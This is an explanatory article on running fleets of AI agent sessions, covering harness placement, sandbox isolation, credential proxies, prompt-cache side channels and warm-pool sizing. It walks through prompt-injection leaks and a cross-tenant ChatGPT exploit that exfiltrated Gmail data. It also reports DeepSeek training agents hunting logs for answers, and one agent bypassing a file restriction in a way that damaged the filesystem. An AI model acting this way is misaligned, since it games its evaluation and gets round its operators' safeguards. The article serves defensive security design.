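# Running many AI agent sessions at once: isolation, queueing and checks on workers

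## What a fleet of agent sessions consists of

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a file editor. It works through a task by using a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step. Programmers first used agents one at a time on their own computers. Platforms now run dozens or thousands at once, often on rented machines that are created for a single task and deleted afterward. Cursor, which makes a code editor, sells coding agents that run this way, as do OpenAI with Codex and Anthropic with Claude Code.

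Two systems have unusually detailed public descriptions. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people install on their own hardware. It can also send work to rented machines. Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service, where other companies run agents built on its Claude models.

### One task from request to result

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the request opens a **session**, which is one continuing piece of agent work with its own history, files and permissions. If the programmer asks for a change the next morning, the session continues. Each stretch of activity in a session, from an input to the agent's finished response, is a **turn**.

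A language model only produces text, so it needs another program, the **harness**, to act for it. The harness sends the model the instructions, the history so far and a list of tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run the test suite. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. Programmers call this cycle the loop, and even a small bug fix can take many passes through it.

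The commands run in a **sandbox**, a restricted environment that limits what code can read, change or reach over the network. The sandbox is on a **worker**, the machine or process that carries out the session's work for the platform. In OpenClaw's design, the sandbox and the worker are nearly the same thing, because the boundary is the whole rented machine. The **gateway** is the trusted central service that assigns sessions to workers, holds credentials such as model providers' keys, and keeps the lasting record. When several customers share machines, each customer is a **tenant**, and the platform must keep each tenant's work and data separate.

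OpenClaw's *session lifecycle* documentation, as of September 2026, describes how these parts work together when a user sends a session to the cloud. The gateway stops admitting turns locally, waits for active work to finish, checks the project's source and leases a machine. The machine runs its setup commands, enrols with the gateway, installs the exact OpenClaw build the gateway specifies and receives the session's files. The worker owns the session only after these steps are complete, and the next turn runs there.

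During the turn, the worker commits each complete message to the gateway's transcript, including tool results. When the turn ends, the gateway collects the changed files, stores a recoverable copy in Git, the standard version-control system, and then applies the changes to its own copy of the project. If someone has edited the same file on the gateway in the meantime, the gateway keeps the local version, applies everything else and shows the user where to find the cloud version. The programmer reviews the fix on a copy that no longer depends on the rented machine. OpenClaw's *cloud sessions* page calls a session's placement "disposable" because the session continues to exist after the machine is gone.

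### Why one machine stops sufficing

OpenClaw originally ran the harness, the tools and the model calls in one gateway process on one computer. OpenClaw's *Cloud workers plan*, a design proposal from July 2026, lists the drawbacks: the machine limits the available computing power, long tasks occupy it, and parallel tasks compete for it. Web services solved the same problem long ago by using many identical servers, any of which can take the next request. That solution doesn't suit agent sessions well because it relies on requests that usually finish quickly and leave little behind on the server.

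A session can last for days. In an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026, nine parallel Claude agents spent a total of 800 hours on one AI safety research problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That averages about 89 hours per agent. Rented machines often don't last that long. The cloud profile that OpenClaw suggests to new users ends a lease after four hours, or after 45 minutes without activity, so a long session has to move between machines.

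A session also builds up half-edited files, installed packages, running test servers and a history of the work on its worker. Another machine can't continue the session until it has a copy of the parts it needs. The agent also runs code that nobody has reviewed, and a web page or source file may contain hidden instructions that divert the model (a prompt injection). On a shared machine without strong isolation, such a session could read the files of all the others.

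Agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which summarises a study by the company. A waiting session needs almost no processor time, but it still holds memory, disk space and perhaps a whole leased machine. If the same percentage held across a fleet, about 200 of 1,000 open sessions would be working at any moment. The platform saves money on the other 800 only if it can suspend them and restore them intact.

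OpenClaw can suspend an idle cloud session. The user then pays only to store a snapshot, and the next message starts a replacement machine. The gateway does not suspend sessions with an active turn, queued messages or unmerged results. Agents also wait for other machines. In *Crazy Agent Scale*, Wroblewski (2026) reports that Clement Pang, who builds the orchestration system Intent, advises against having an agent sleep in a loop until automated tests finish, because this wastes tokens. He suggests using a small script to watch for the signal and wake the agent.

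### How large the fleets are

The largest figure comes from Anthropic, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of proposed public metrics, in September 2026. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both numbers describe the same agents, each agent made a decision roughly every 80 seconds on average, and the platform handled more than 370 decisions a second.

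Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. These are the company's own counts, and an agent is not quite the same unit as a session, since one session can start several helper agents. Still, the agents produce far more than people can follow by eye.

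Other fleets are large in the number of jobs they complete. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* reports that average for the security company's email classifiers over the month to 28 October 2026. This is a daily rate, so comparing it with the 30,000 requires knowing how long each investigation takes. The average number of jobs in progress equals the arrival rate times the average length of a job. At one minute per investigation, 77,800 a day would mean about 54 running at once; at an hour each, more than 3,200. A platform for short jobs therefore mostly has to start and finish them quickly, while one for long jobs has to keep many unfinished jobs going. The nine researchers' helpers in Anthropic's demonstration were a tiny fleet by either measure, but each needed its state to survive for days.

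### Three places to put the harness

Once the tools run on another machine, the designer has to decide whether to run the harness there too. OpenClaw's plan compares three placements. Its developers describe crash behaviour in detail only for the design they chose, so some of the entries on crashes are inferred from where the parts run.

| Placement | Model credentials | Network trips in a turn | If the worker dies | If the gateway dies |
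|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness on the gateway, tools on the worker | Gateway | One to the worker per tool call | The running command and unsynced files go; history and harness survive | The turn stops; the saved history remains for recovery |
| Everything on the worker | Worker | None through the gateway; model calls go straight to the provider | The turn, unsynced files and any history not yet copied elsewhere go | The turn can continue |
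| Harness and tools on the worker, model calls through the gateway | Gateway | One to the gateway per model call | The turn, the unfinished message and unsynced files go | The active model call fails, and with it the turn |

The plan acknowledges that the first placement, which it attributes to Cursor, has the safest failure behaviour, but rejects it because of network delay. OpenClaw's tools for reading, editing and searching files run as ordinary operations inside the harness process. If the files were on another machine, each operation would require a network trip, unless the developers rewrote the tools to make larger remote requests.

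How much the third placement saves depends on what the agent does. If a turn has 20 model calls whose replies contain 60 tool calls in total, the first placement needs 60 trips and the third needs 20. But if each reply contains only one tool call, the two placements need nearly the same number of trips, and the third sends more data because every model call carries its context up to the gateway. The case for the third placement is strongest when the agent requests tools in batches or when a single search touches hundreds of files.

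Putting everything on the worker is simple, but it would send model credentials to throwaway machines, and the gateway could no longer control which models a session uses or audit the calls. Moving a session would also change the identity that calls the provider, which would invalidate the prompt cache, the provider's stored work on text it has already processed.

The drawback of the third placement, which OpenClaw chose, is that a worker can't call the model without the gateway. If the gateway goes down mid-turn, the platform marks the turn as failed and retries it as a new turn after reconnection. The plan rules out replaying the interrupted model call, because a replay might bill the user twice or run the same tool twice. The gateway also relays all prompts and streamed output for its workers, so it can become a bottleneck. The plan therefore calls for a limit on concurrent workers and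 for ways to slow or refuse work under load.

The product has since drifted from the plan. As of November 2026, OpenClaw's *Cloud Workers* documentation describes two modes. OpenClaw's own harness runs on the worker, as planned, but Codex runs on the gateway and sends its commands to the remote machine. The plan had rejected that placement as the main architecture, but it also suggests a reason for using it with Codex. Outside harnesses make their own model calls with their own credentials, so keeping Codex on the gateway keeps those credentials there too.

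The rule that workers hold no secrets is also less strict now. Under the plan, only the gateway could push code to GitHub. In the later documentation, the gateway binds a shared GitHub identity to the worker's commands, and the agent pushes directly.

### Anthropic's separation of log, harness and sandbox

Anthropic's engineers started with a design close to the second placement and later abandoned it. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this first version, in which the session's record, the harness and the sandbox shared one container, a packaged environment for running programs. File edits were direct operations, and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services. But when a container failed, its session was lost.

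A container that stopped responding was in some ways worse. The engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a harness bug, a dropped network packet and a dead container all looked alike. To tell them apart, someone had to open a command line inside the container, but it often held a customer's data, so in practice they could hardly debug at all. The harness was also designed to work on things located alongside it, so customers who wanted an agent to reach systems in their private networks had to link those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Code written by the model ran in the same environment as credentials, so an attacker could get them with a prompt injection that only made the model read that environment.

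In the redesign, each part can fail without taking down the others. The session is now an append-only log (the system adds events but never removes them), stored outside both the harness and the sandbox. The harness writes to it with `emitEvent`. If the harness crashes, the platform starts a new one with `wake`, which fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, passing a name and an input to `execute` and receiving text back. If the container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, and if the model retries, the platform can build a new container from a standard recipe.

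The log also helps when a long task produces more text than fits in the model's context window, the amount it can take in at once. The harness must then summarise or drop older material, and it can be hard to know in advance what a later turn will need. Because the log keeps the originals, the harness can fetch earlier material again, such as the events that led up to a particular action.

A crash can still lose or repeat work. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) states that the service checkpoints a container when its session goes idle, so a container that dies mid-turn may well lose recent file changes. If a harness dies after a command has run but before the result reaches the log, the harness that resumes from the last event can't tell from the log alone whether the command took effect. That hardly matters for a test run, but it might matter a lot for a payment or a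 database change. OpenClaw's rule of failing the whole turn avoids a silent replay, but the new turn can still start from files that the old one left half changed.

The separation also made sessions respond sooner, because the model can start work before any container exists. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%. The separation also lets customers run the sandbox inside their own networks while Anthropic runs the harness, and it lets one harness use several sandboxes.

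Anthropic chose the placement that OpenClaw's developers had rejected, in which each tool use requires one network call. Distance probably explains much of the difference. In Anthropic's default arrangement, the harness and the sandbox both run on infrastructure that the company manages, so calls between them should be quick. An OpenClaw gateway may run on a computer in someone's home while the worker runs in a distant data centre.

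### Four questions before a session starts

Whatever the architecture, the platform has to make some decisions for each session, including where and when it runs. OpenClaw can run a session on the gateway's own machine, a paired device the user already owns, or a cloud worker. A free machine isn't enough if the model provider is at its limit, and Abnormal AI's engineers name model calls, not workers, as their bottleneck.

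The platform must also track whose authority the session runs under. In OpenClaw, an operator with ordinary write permission can move a session to a paired device, but moving it to a cloud profile requires administrator permission. Agents can request workers too, but under the plan a session on a worker can't dispatch more workers, so one request can't start an endless chain of them.

A worker with an outdated or altered harness could mishandle the session without the gateway detecting it, so OpenClaw's gateway sends each worker a software package identified by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Under the plan, the gateway then issues the worker a short-lived credential that names the machine, the one session it may serve, the operations it may request and the hash of its software.

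## Separating one session from another

OpenClaw's gateway issues a credential that limits what a worker can request from the gateway, but the credential can't stop one session from reading another's files if both run on the same machine. Sessions can also share an operating-system kernel, a network, credentials, stored memories and a model provider's cache. Each of these needs its own barrier because, for example, a strong boundary around the machine doesn't stop two sessions from sharing a password.

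Platform designers usually start with the boundary around running code, because the other controls depend on it. Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment* explains that code with access to the host's credentials and network connections can bypass permission checks. The company, which sells access-control software, recommends running agent workloads in virtual machines with a fixed time limit.

### Four boundaries around running code

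The weakest form of isolation gives each session its own working directory. This keeps two agents from accidentally overwriting the same file and requires almost nothing extra, but if both run under one user account, either can still open the other's files. Codex sessions on OpenClaw's remote machines have this limitation. OpenClaw's *Cloud worker security model*, documentation from autumn 2026, warns that the managed workspace "is not an OS sandbox" and advises users who need isolation to run the agent under a separate account with few permissions.

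A container gives a session its own view of the files, processes and network. But all containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests for memory, disks and devices (system calls). *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a single kernel bug therefore exposes all the containers.

gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, making only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker has to take over gVisor first and then find a flaw that those remaining requests can reach.

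Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda and Fargate services, runs small virtual machines (microVMs) that each have their own kernel and only a few emulated devices. Kata Containers puts each container inside a lightweight virtual machine, so developers can keep using their container tools. Code that takes over the guest's kernel still has to escape from the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) makes this argument for microVMs and lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial services for running agent code, as Firecracker users. The argument is based on how little of the host a guest can reach, not on a count of failed attacks. *SideKernel* also does not settle how microVMs compare with tools such as macOS's Seatbelt, which enforce strict rules inside a shared kernel.

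It may not be clear from a product's name which boundary it uses. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running containers across many machines, and its Agent Sandbox project adds long-lived sandboxes. Red Hat, which distributes a version of Agent Sandbox, warned in July 2026 that these sandboxes run directly on the machine's kernel unless Kata is used. An administrator can add Kata, which runs the sandbox inside a virtual machine, by setting one field in a template. In Red Hat's demonstration, malicious code broke out of the standard sandbox and reached the cluster's secrets, but it could not leave the virtual machine when Kata was on. Red Hat recommends Kata for any workload that might run AI-generated code, which includes nearly every coding agent.

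An agent can also crash a shared kernel without any attacker. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent ran a text search over every file on the system, which read a special kernel file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. In another case, commands meant to attack a separate test machine ran inside the agent's own container and crashed the kernel.

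DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, which gives the physical server a second layer of protection. The containers within one virtual machine still share its kernel, so one container can crash the others. DeepSeek can limit the damage by keeping different users' sandboxes on separate machines, but then fewer sandboxes fit on each server.

### What the stronger boundaries cost

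DeepSeek's production figures cover containers and microVMs on the same platform. For gVisor, *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports overheads from a healthcare deployment.

| Boundary | What an attacker must break | Reported cost on agent workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Separate working directories | Nothing, if the sessions share a user account | Almost none |
| Container | The shared kernel | At least 3,200 ran on one server (Huang and colleagues) |
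| gVisor | gVisor, then the host's kernel | 2–5 milliseconds per new connection; sequential file reads about 20–40% slower (*Caging the Agents*) |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | The guest's kernel, then the virtual machine monitor | At least 800 Firecracker machines ran on one server (Huang and colleagues) |

DeepSeek's two densities are levels at which its servers ran stably, not hard limits. At those densities, splitting each server's roughly 1.6 TB of memory evenly would give each container about 0.5 GB and each microVM about 2 GB. Some of this roughly fourfold difference may come from the work, since DeepSeek uses microVMs for different jobs, such as security tasks. A server that Huang and colleagues tracked for a day peaked at 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs, only a twofold difference.

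Processor time is rarely the constraint. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. Startup time matters little for long sessions. *Tracekit Box* gives a Firecracker boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, and DeepSeek's median microVM ran for 15.5 minutes, so a 0.3-second boot would take about 0.03% of that time.

Startup time matters more if a platform opens a new sandbox for every command. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds, too short to justify starting a container or microVM. It confines such calls with the Linux kernel's own restrictions instead and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, but the calls then share a kernel again.

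gVisor's few milliseconds per connection disappear beside the 0.5 to 3 seconds that the healthcare agents wait for a model's reply. The slower file reads didn't hurt those agents because they spend little of their time on files. A coding agent that compiles a large project or searches thousands of files could well notice, and some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor may handle differently.

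A microVM's main overhead is memory, because it tends to keep whatever it has used. When a test run ends, its memory is free inside the guest, but the host can't reclaim it unless the guest reports it as free. The host and the guest may also each cache a copy of the same file. On a test cluster, DeepSeek cut peak memory by 40.2% by letting microVMs share one cached copy. Separately, having guests clear unused file data and report free memory cut average memory use by 21.2%.

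The harness can already detect when it is waiting for the model and when a tool has finished, and *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) uses these signals to free memory. It keeps the harness's memory apart from each tool's, so the host can move the harness's share to disk during a long wait and discard the tool's share as soon as the tool exits. On six recorded tasks in each of three harnesses, it used 34% to 45% less memory than Firecracker machines that already reported free memory, but the harnesses took 1% to 5% longer. The memory figures leave out what the machines held before each task began, so the saving on a whole server would be smaller.

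A virtual machine can use much less memory than DeepSeek's if the developer gives up compatibility. Limaye (2026), in *Six Numbers from Running 1,500 AI Agents Simultaneously*, reports fitting 1,500 virtual machines into 139 GB, or about 93 MB each, while all of them were calling a model. Instead of a guest kernel, each machine has a small program that handles the roughly 30 system calls his agents need. The machines also share the memory pages of one Python snapshot until an agent changes them. These figures are self-reported, and a coding agent that installs arbitrary packages would probably need more than 30 system calls. The range from 93 MB to 2 GB suggests that memory use depends at least as much on what runs inside the isolation boundary as on the boundary itself.

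### Files left behind

A sandbox doesn't isolate two sessions from each other if both run inside it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes this problem in GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and publish. Each user had a separate container, but all the GPTs that a user opened shared that container. A GPT published by a stranger could therefore read and overwrite files that the user had given to a private GPT. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

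OpenClaw keeps sessions separate by giving each one its own cloud worker, which is removed when the session ends. Machines that outlast a session are riskier. OpenClaw's July plan allows permanent shared hosts only for development, because a worker on one can read unrelated data.

A saved disk image can also carry leftover data from one session into another. At DeepSeek, agents build environments in which other agents later train. The platform gives the two groups separate accounts and deletes leftover build data before saving an image, so that the image doesn't contain the answers to a task. This precaution was necessary because agents in training had searched logs and internal files for answers. When DeepSeek restricted access to those files, one agent tried to bypass the restriction with a low-level filesystem operation, which damaged the filesystem and forced it to shut down.

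### Restricting the network

Under default-deny networking, the platform blocks all of a sandbox's connections except those to destinations on a list. DeepSeek gives each sandbox a small filter that checks every connection's address, port and protocol. A task might have access to Python's package index but not to JavaScript's, and the training system can change the list between stages of a task.

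According to OpenClaw's July plan, GitHub's Copilot coding agent also blocks network traffic by default but allows access to package registries. OpenAI's Codex cloud has network access while it installs dependencies, then removes the secrets and goes offline before the agent starts.

An allowed destination may give agents access to more than the operator intended. DeepSeek's agents used a service for downloading Go packages to fetch source code from GitHub, and installed newer versions of packages that already contained the feature they were supposed to write. Rules that cover only domains can't prevent this. *Sandlock* argues for rules on the type and path of each web request, which would let an operator allow downloads from a registry while refusing uploads to it.

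OpenClaw's plan was stricter than any allowlist, because the worker would have no direct network access. All its traffic would pass through an encrypted tunnel that the gateway opened. The plan still did not use the term "zero egress", because data could leave through the model.

A password can leak without the worker making a forbidden connection. Suppose the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions to look for a password in the project. It opens the file, and the harness adds the text to the session's history. The next model call sends that history through the gateway to the model provider. If the agent then asks for a web search, the gateway sends the search service the agent's query, which may include the password.

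The text reaches the provider and the search service, so the harm depends on who can read it there. The plan calls for recording this traffic and showing it to the operator, which helps afterwards but doesn't block it. An operator who can't accept the risk has to remove the search tool or keep the sensitive files out of the session.

The autumn documentation also makes the operator responsible for controlling direct network access. OpenClaw doesn't change the hosting provider's firewall, so users have to restrict outbound traffic there themselves when a task requires it. The worker itself now opens the connection to the gateway, so the firewall has to allow at least outbound traffic to the gateway.

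Testing a network block matters as much as the policy itself, because the block can have gaps. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) described a path to the public internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code.

### A leak between ChatGPT accounts

The same researchers later found a path between customers, which they published on 8 September 2026, according to OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026). ChatGPT ran each account's code in a container that couldn't contact other accounts' containers. But the containers needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all reach one internal package service.

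TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that that service let containers attach notes to the packages it stored. A container on one account could write a note, and a container on another could read it moments later. The attacker also had to get the victim to use a prepared prompt or shared conversation that told the victim's agent to look for instructions in the notes. In the demonstration, the agent fetched email data through the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session within one turn that otherwise looked normal.

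eSecurity Planet reports in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* that the channel had closed before the researchers finished their report, and that OpenAI confirmed it had retired the package service. The researchers were demonstrating the flaw, and neither outlet describes a real theft.

The attack worked without breaking any container. The containers needed to read packages, but they could also write to the package service, where every tenant could read what they wrote. A read-only package service, or a separate one for each tenant, would have removed the channel. Any service that all sandboxes can reach, such as a log collector or build cache, is worth checking for the same flaw.

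### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

The usual defence against a stolen credential is to limit what it can do. Anthropic's engineers decided this wasn't enough for Managed Agents, because it relies on a guess about what a model can't do with a limited token, and models keep improving. A stolen token could also let an attacker start new sessions without the original restrictions. The engineers instead used two methods to keep credentials where code in the sandbox can't reach them.

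When the platform sets up a sandbox, it uses the access token for a Git repository to clone the project and connects the clone to the remote, so the agent can pull and push without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is kept after setup. If it were in the project's own configuration, any code in the sandbox could read it, so presumably something outside the sandbox adds it to each request. OpenClaw's plan describes Claude Code on the web as working that way, with a proxy that holds the real token and accepts pushes only to the session's own branch.

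For other services, the platform stores credentials in a vault. When the agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy looks up the matching credential in the vault and contacts the service itself, so even the harness never sees the credential. *Tracekit Box* also offers this feature, and reports finding no such feature in E2B, NVIDIA's OpenShell or Anthropic's own tool for confining agents on a local computer.

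A vault prevents credential theft, but the agent can still misuse whatever access the proxy gives it. In the ChatGPT demonstration, the attacker did not need the victim's Gmail credentials, because the victim's agent made the request. A proxy that restricts pushes to one branch helps because it limits what the agent can do as well as hiding the token.

A rented machine can carry cloud credentials that nobody deliberately put there, because many cloud providers offer an internal address from which any program on the machine can fetch them. OpenClaw's plan requires operators to block this address or confirm that it is absent. According to the autumn documentation, the gateway also checks rented Amazon machines for such credentials before setup.

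### The GitHub token on OpenClaw's workers

Under OpenClaw's July plan, an agent on a worker could make commits, which requires no password, and the gateway would inspect them before pushing. Workers could also run any command without approval, because the disposable machines received no credentials and approving each command would have protected nothing.

In OpenClaw's autumn documentation, the gateway sends its shared GitHub access token to the worker at the start of a turn. It ties delivery to the repository session and keeps renewing the token only while the caller, session and worker stay the same. The worker saves the token in a private directory for that turn. Each time the agent runs a command, a launcher reads the token and passes it only to that command's process. When the turn's commands have finished, the worker deletes the directory.

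These steps keep the token out of logs and stop an old process from automatically receiving a new token. Other processes running under the same operating-system user can still read the token, because they can read the worker's files. OpenClaw acknowledges this and notes that those processes include background commands the agent started in earlier turns. If a prompt injection leaves a program running after one turn, that program can read the token that arrives with a later turn.

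How much a worker's GitHub token exposes depends on the account it belongs to. OpenClaw controls when the worker receives the token, but the token's permissions determine what the worker can do with it. If the shared account can write to 50 repositories, the token may work on all 50, and a stolen copy could work from another computer until it expires or someone revokes it. The plan had limited the damage from a compromised session to its copy of the project and whatever could leave through recorded channels, but a broad token and an open firewall expose much more.

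Damage on a cloud worker stays within one session because the machine serves only that session. A paired device may host several sessions, and OpenClaw recommends a separate account on the device for anyone who needs protection from an agent's earlier commands.

OpenClaw still uses its original approach in some cases. When Codex runs on the gateway and uses the worker only for commands, the gateway publishes the code and the GitHub token stays there. This is also true when a user publishes changes from the control interface. Operators can get close to the July guarantee by choosing these routes, but the agent then can't push from the worker.

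### Memories that outlast a session

Some agents deliberately share information between sessions by saving notes for later ones. The platform must ensure that only the right sessions can read these notes. Saved notes can also leak private information. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes weaknesses in ChatGPT that could let an attacker extract personal details from a user's saved memories.

Systems usually separate sessions by keeping session data outside the sandbox and having a trusted service decide what each session may read. OpenClaw's session databases stay on the gateway, and a worker can't request another session's data by naming it. Under the plan, the gateway also creates the identifiers for new history entries, so a worker can't insert text into someone else's conversation.

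That separates users from one another but not one user's sessions. If an injected instruction causes an agent to save a false note, an agent in a later session may treat the note as something the user wanted. Keeping separate memories for each project would limit how far the note spreads, but would make memory somewhat less convenient.

### Shared model caches

Sessions on different continents can still share a cache at the model provider. The provider can store its work on one prompt and reuse it for any later prompt that begins with the same text, which makes the reply start sooner. If customers share the cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins, send that text, and time the reply. A fast start suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

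In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 providers shared cached prompts between accounts (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so that no real customer could have sent the same text. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers measured the time to the first piece of output. They compared 250 of these timings with 250 for completely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

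Researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which, including OpenAI, shared a cache between customers from different organisations. At six of those seven, the researchers could time replies from the customer's side. Their average precision in telling cached prompts from new ones ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, where guessing would give about 0.5. OpenAI's sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for searching. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared the cache only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers disclosed their results.

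The audit showed that an attacker could confirm a guess, but not that they could read an unknown prompt. Later attacks build up a prompt by testing possible continuations, and *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three that reconstructed victims' prompts with complete success under their test conditions.

Heavy traffic on a server doesn't reliably stop an attacker from detecting a victim's prompt in the cache. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud as background load while a victim sent one secret prompt and a probe looked for it. At three-quarters of the server's capacity, the attacker's advantage over guessing was between 0.66 and 0.98 across three runs. The probe did worst when the cache was fullest. At a median cache use of 94%, the server had deleted the victim's entry before the probe looked for it in 26% to 32% of the trials in which the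 victim sent the secret.

The simplest barrier is a separate cache for each customer, but then customers can't benefit when their prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of agent instructions. *Governing the KV Cache* traces the leak to caches that look up entries by text alone. It proposes adding a secret tied to the authenticated user, and reports that a variant can still reuse text between users. *Mirage* (2026) keeps the shared cache and disguises response times only when requests look like probing, so its protection depends on detecting probes.

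A provider can separate only the customers it can tell apart. *CacheProbe* (2026) found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted Groq, Fireworks or OpenAI directly. However, separate accounts shared caches when the same tests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, using its default credentials. This is probably because the provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one. At Groq, every cross-account response that reported a cached-token count showed a match. At OpenAI, 4.8% of cross-account requests showed one.

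An agent gateway that makes every model call with one set of credentials puts its users in the same position. This hardly matters when the gateway serves one person, as OpenClaw's often does. A company that runs one gateway for several clients would need to give each client its own provider account or use a provider that accepts a separate cache key for each.

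## Keeping workers ready: pools and snapshots

When every session gets its own sandbox, the user may have to wait while the platform builds it. Platforms can shorten the wait by building sandboxes ahead of demand or by restoring a saved copy of one. They can also let the agent begin without a sandbox and create one only when the agent needs to run something.

### The steps of a cold start

In a cold start, the platform builds the sandbox from scratch after the session arrives. It can do most of this work earlier if it can predict what the session will need.

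| Step | Possible in advance? | What has to wait for the session |
|---|---|---|
| Start the machine | Yes | Nothing, unless the session needs an unusual size |
| Fetch the image (the packaged system files and tools) | Yes, for images the platform expects | Any other image |
| Copy the repository | Mostly | Recent commits and the user's unsaved changes |
| Install dependencies | Mostly | Packages the agent decides to add |
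| Issue credentials | No | Everything, because the platform doesn't know whose session it will be |

A small virtual machine boots in a fraction of a second on a server that is already running, so the later steps usually take most of the time. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that Amazon runs to create sandboxes for training coding agents. With images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, the median sandbox took 17.4 seconds to create when the server had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy.

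Dependencies are harder to predict. *Readie* (2026) analysed 6,833 agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them the agent imported new packages after its first turn. A pool of generic machines also saves little time for a project whose packages take 40 seconds to install. The engineering blog tianpan.co therefore recommends treating the pool as a cache, with a separate entry for each repository and set of dependencies. An entry goes out of date when the project's dependency list changes, and many projects are used too rarely to justify one.

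### From template to replacement in Agent Sandbox

A **warm pool** is a stock of sandboxes or workers prepared before any session needs them. In Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, a program called the controller manages the stock. The project's Agent Sandbox reference and a walkthrough by Red Hat describe this sequence:

1. An administrator writes a template, which specifies the container image, the computing resources and the network rules.
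2. The administrator creates a warm pool that names the template and a number of sandboxes. The controller starts that many and keeps them running without users.
3. When a session needs a sandbox, the platform creates a claim that names the pool.
4. The controller transfers ownership of a ready sandbox from the pool to the claim, and records the sandbox's name and address so that the platform can connect to it.
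5. The pool is now one short, so the controller starts a replacement.

When a claim expires, the controller deletes the sandbox instead of returning it to the pool. Each sandbox therefore serves only one claim, although a platform could run several sessions under that claim.

If a claim adds its own environment variables or storage volumes, the controller can't use a sandbox that is already running. It has to start a new one from the template, so the session loses the pool's fast start. To keep it, the platform has to send session-specific files and settings after it assigns the sandbox.

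Changes to the template can also take time to reach users. By default, the controller leaves old sandboxes in the pool until sessions claim them, so new sessions may start on the old version for a while even after an administrator fixes a security flaw in the image. A stricter setting deletes unclaimed old sandboxes immediately, but the pool may then run short while the controller replaces them. Neither setting affects sandboxes already in use.

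Google says its hosted version can assign 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds (Royal and Hockin, 2026, *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*). Refilling is slower. Agent Sandbox's *Performance Assessment* puts the sustained limit for one pool at about 70 to 85 new sandboxes a second. If sessions took 300 a second from a single pool of 1,000 and the controller added 85, the pool would be empty in under five seconds. Operators can split the sandboxes among several pools, which refill in parallel.

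### How large the pool must be

If 600 sessions arrive each hour, or 10 a minute, and each lasts 20 minutes, then an average of 10 × 20 = 200 sessions run at once. If the platform takes 60 seconds to prepare a replacement sandbox for each session, an average of 10 × 1 = 10 sandboxes are being prepared at any time.

A pool of 10 would often be empty because arrivals are uneven. If sessions arrive independently at random, the number of sandboxes in preparation follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. Let *S* be the pool's size, counting both the ready sandboxes and those in preparation. A new session gets a sandbox at once if no more than *S* − 1 are in preparation, and the probability of that is

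$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{S-1} \frac{e^{-10}\,10^k}{k!}$$

A pool of 10 serves only about 46% of sessions immediately, while a pool of 15 serves 92% and a pool of 19 serves 99.3%. With a pool of 19, about nine sandboxes are ready and idle on average, which is a small overhead compared with the 200 in use. The 10 in preparation add little to that overhead, since the platform would have to prepare a sandbox for each session anyway.

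The pool can be smaller when preparation is faster. If preparation takes 30 seconds, 12 sandboxes do slightly better than 19 did at 60 seconds. Using more images requires more sandboxes. If the same 600 sessions were spread evenly over 10 images, each image would need its own pool of five to reach at least 99.3%, or 50 sandboxes in all.

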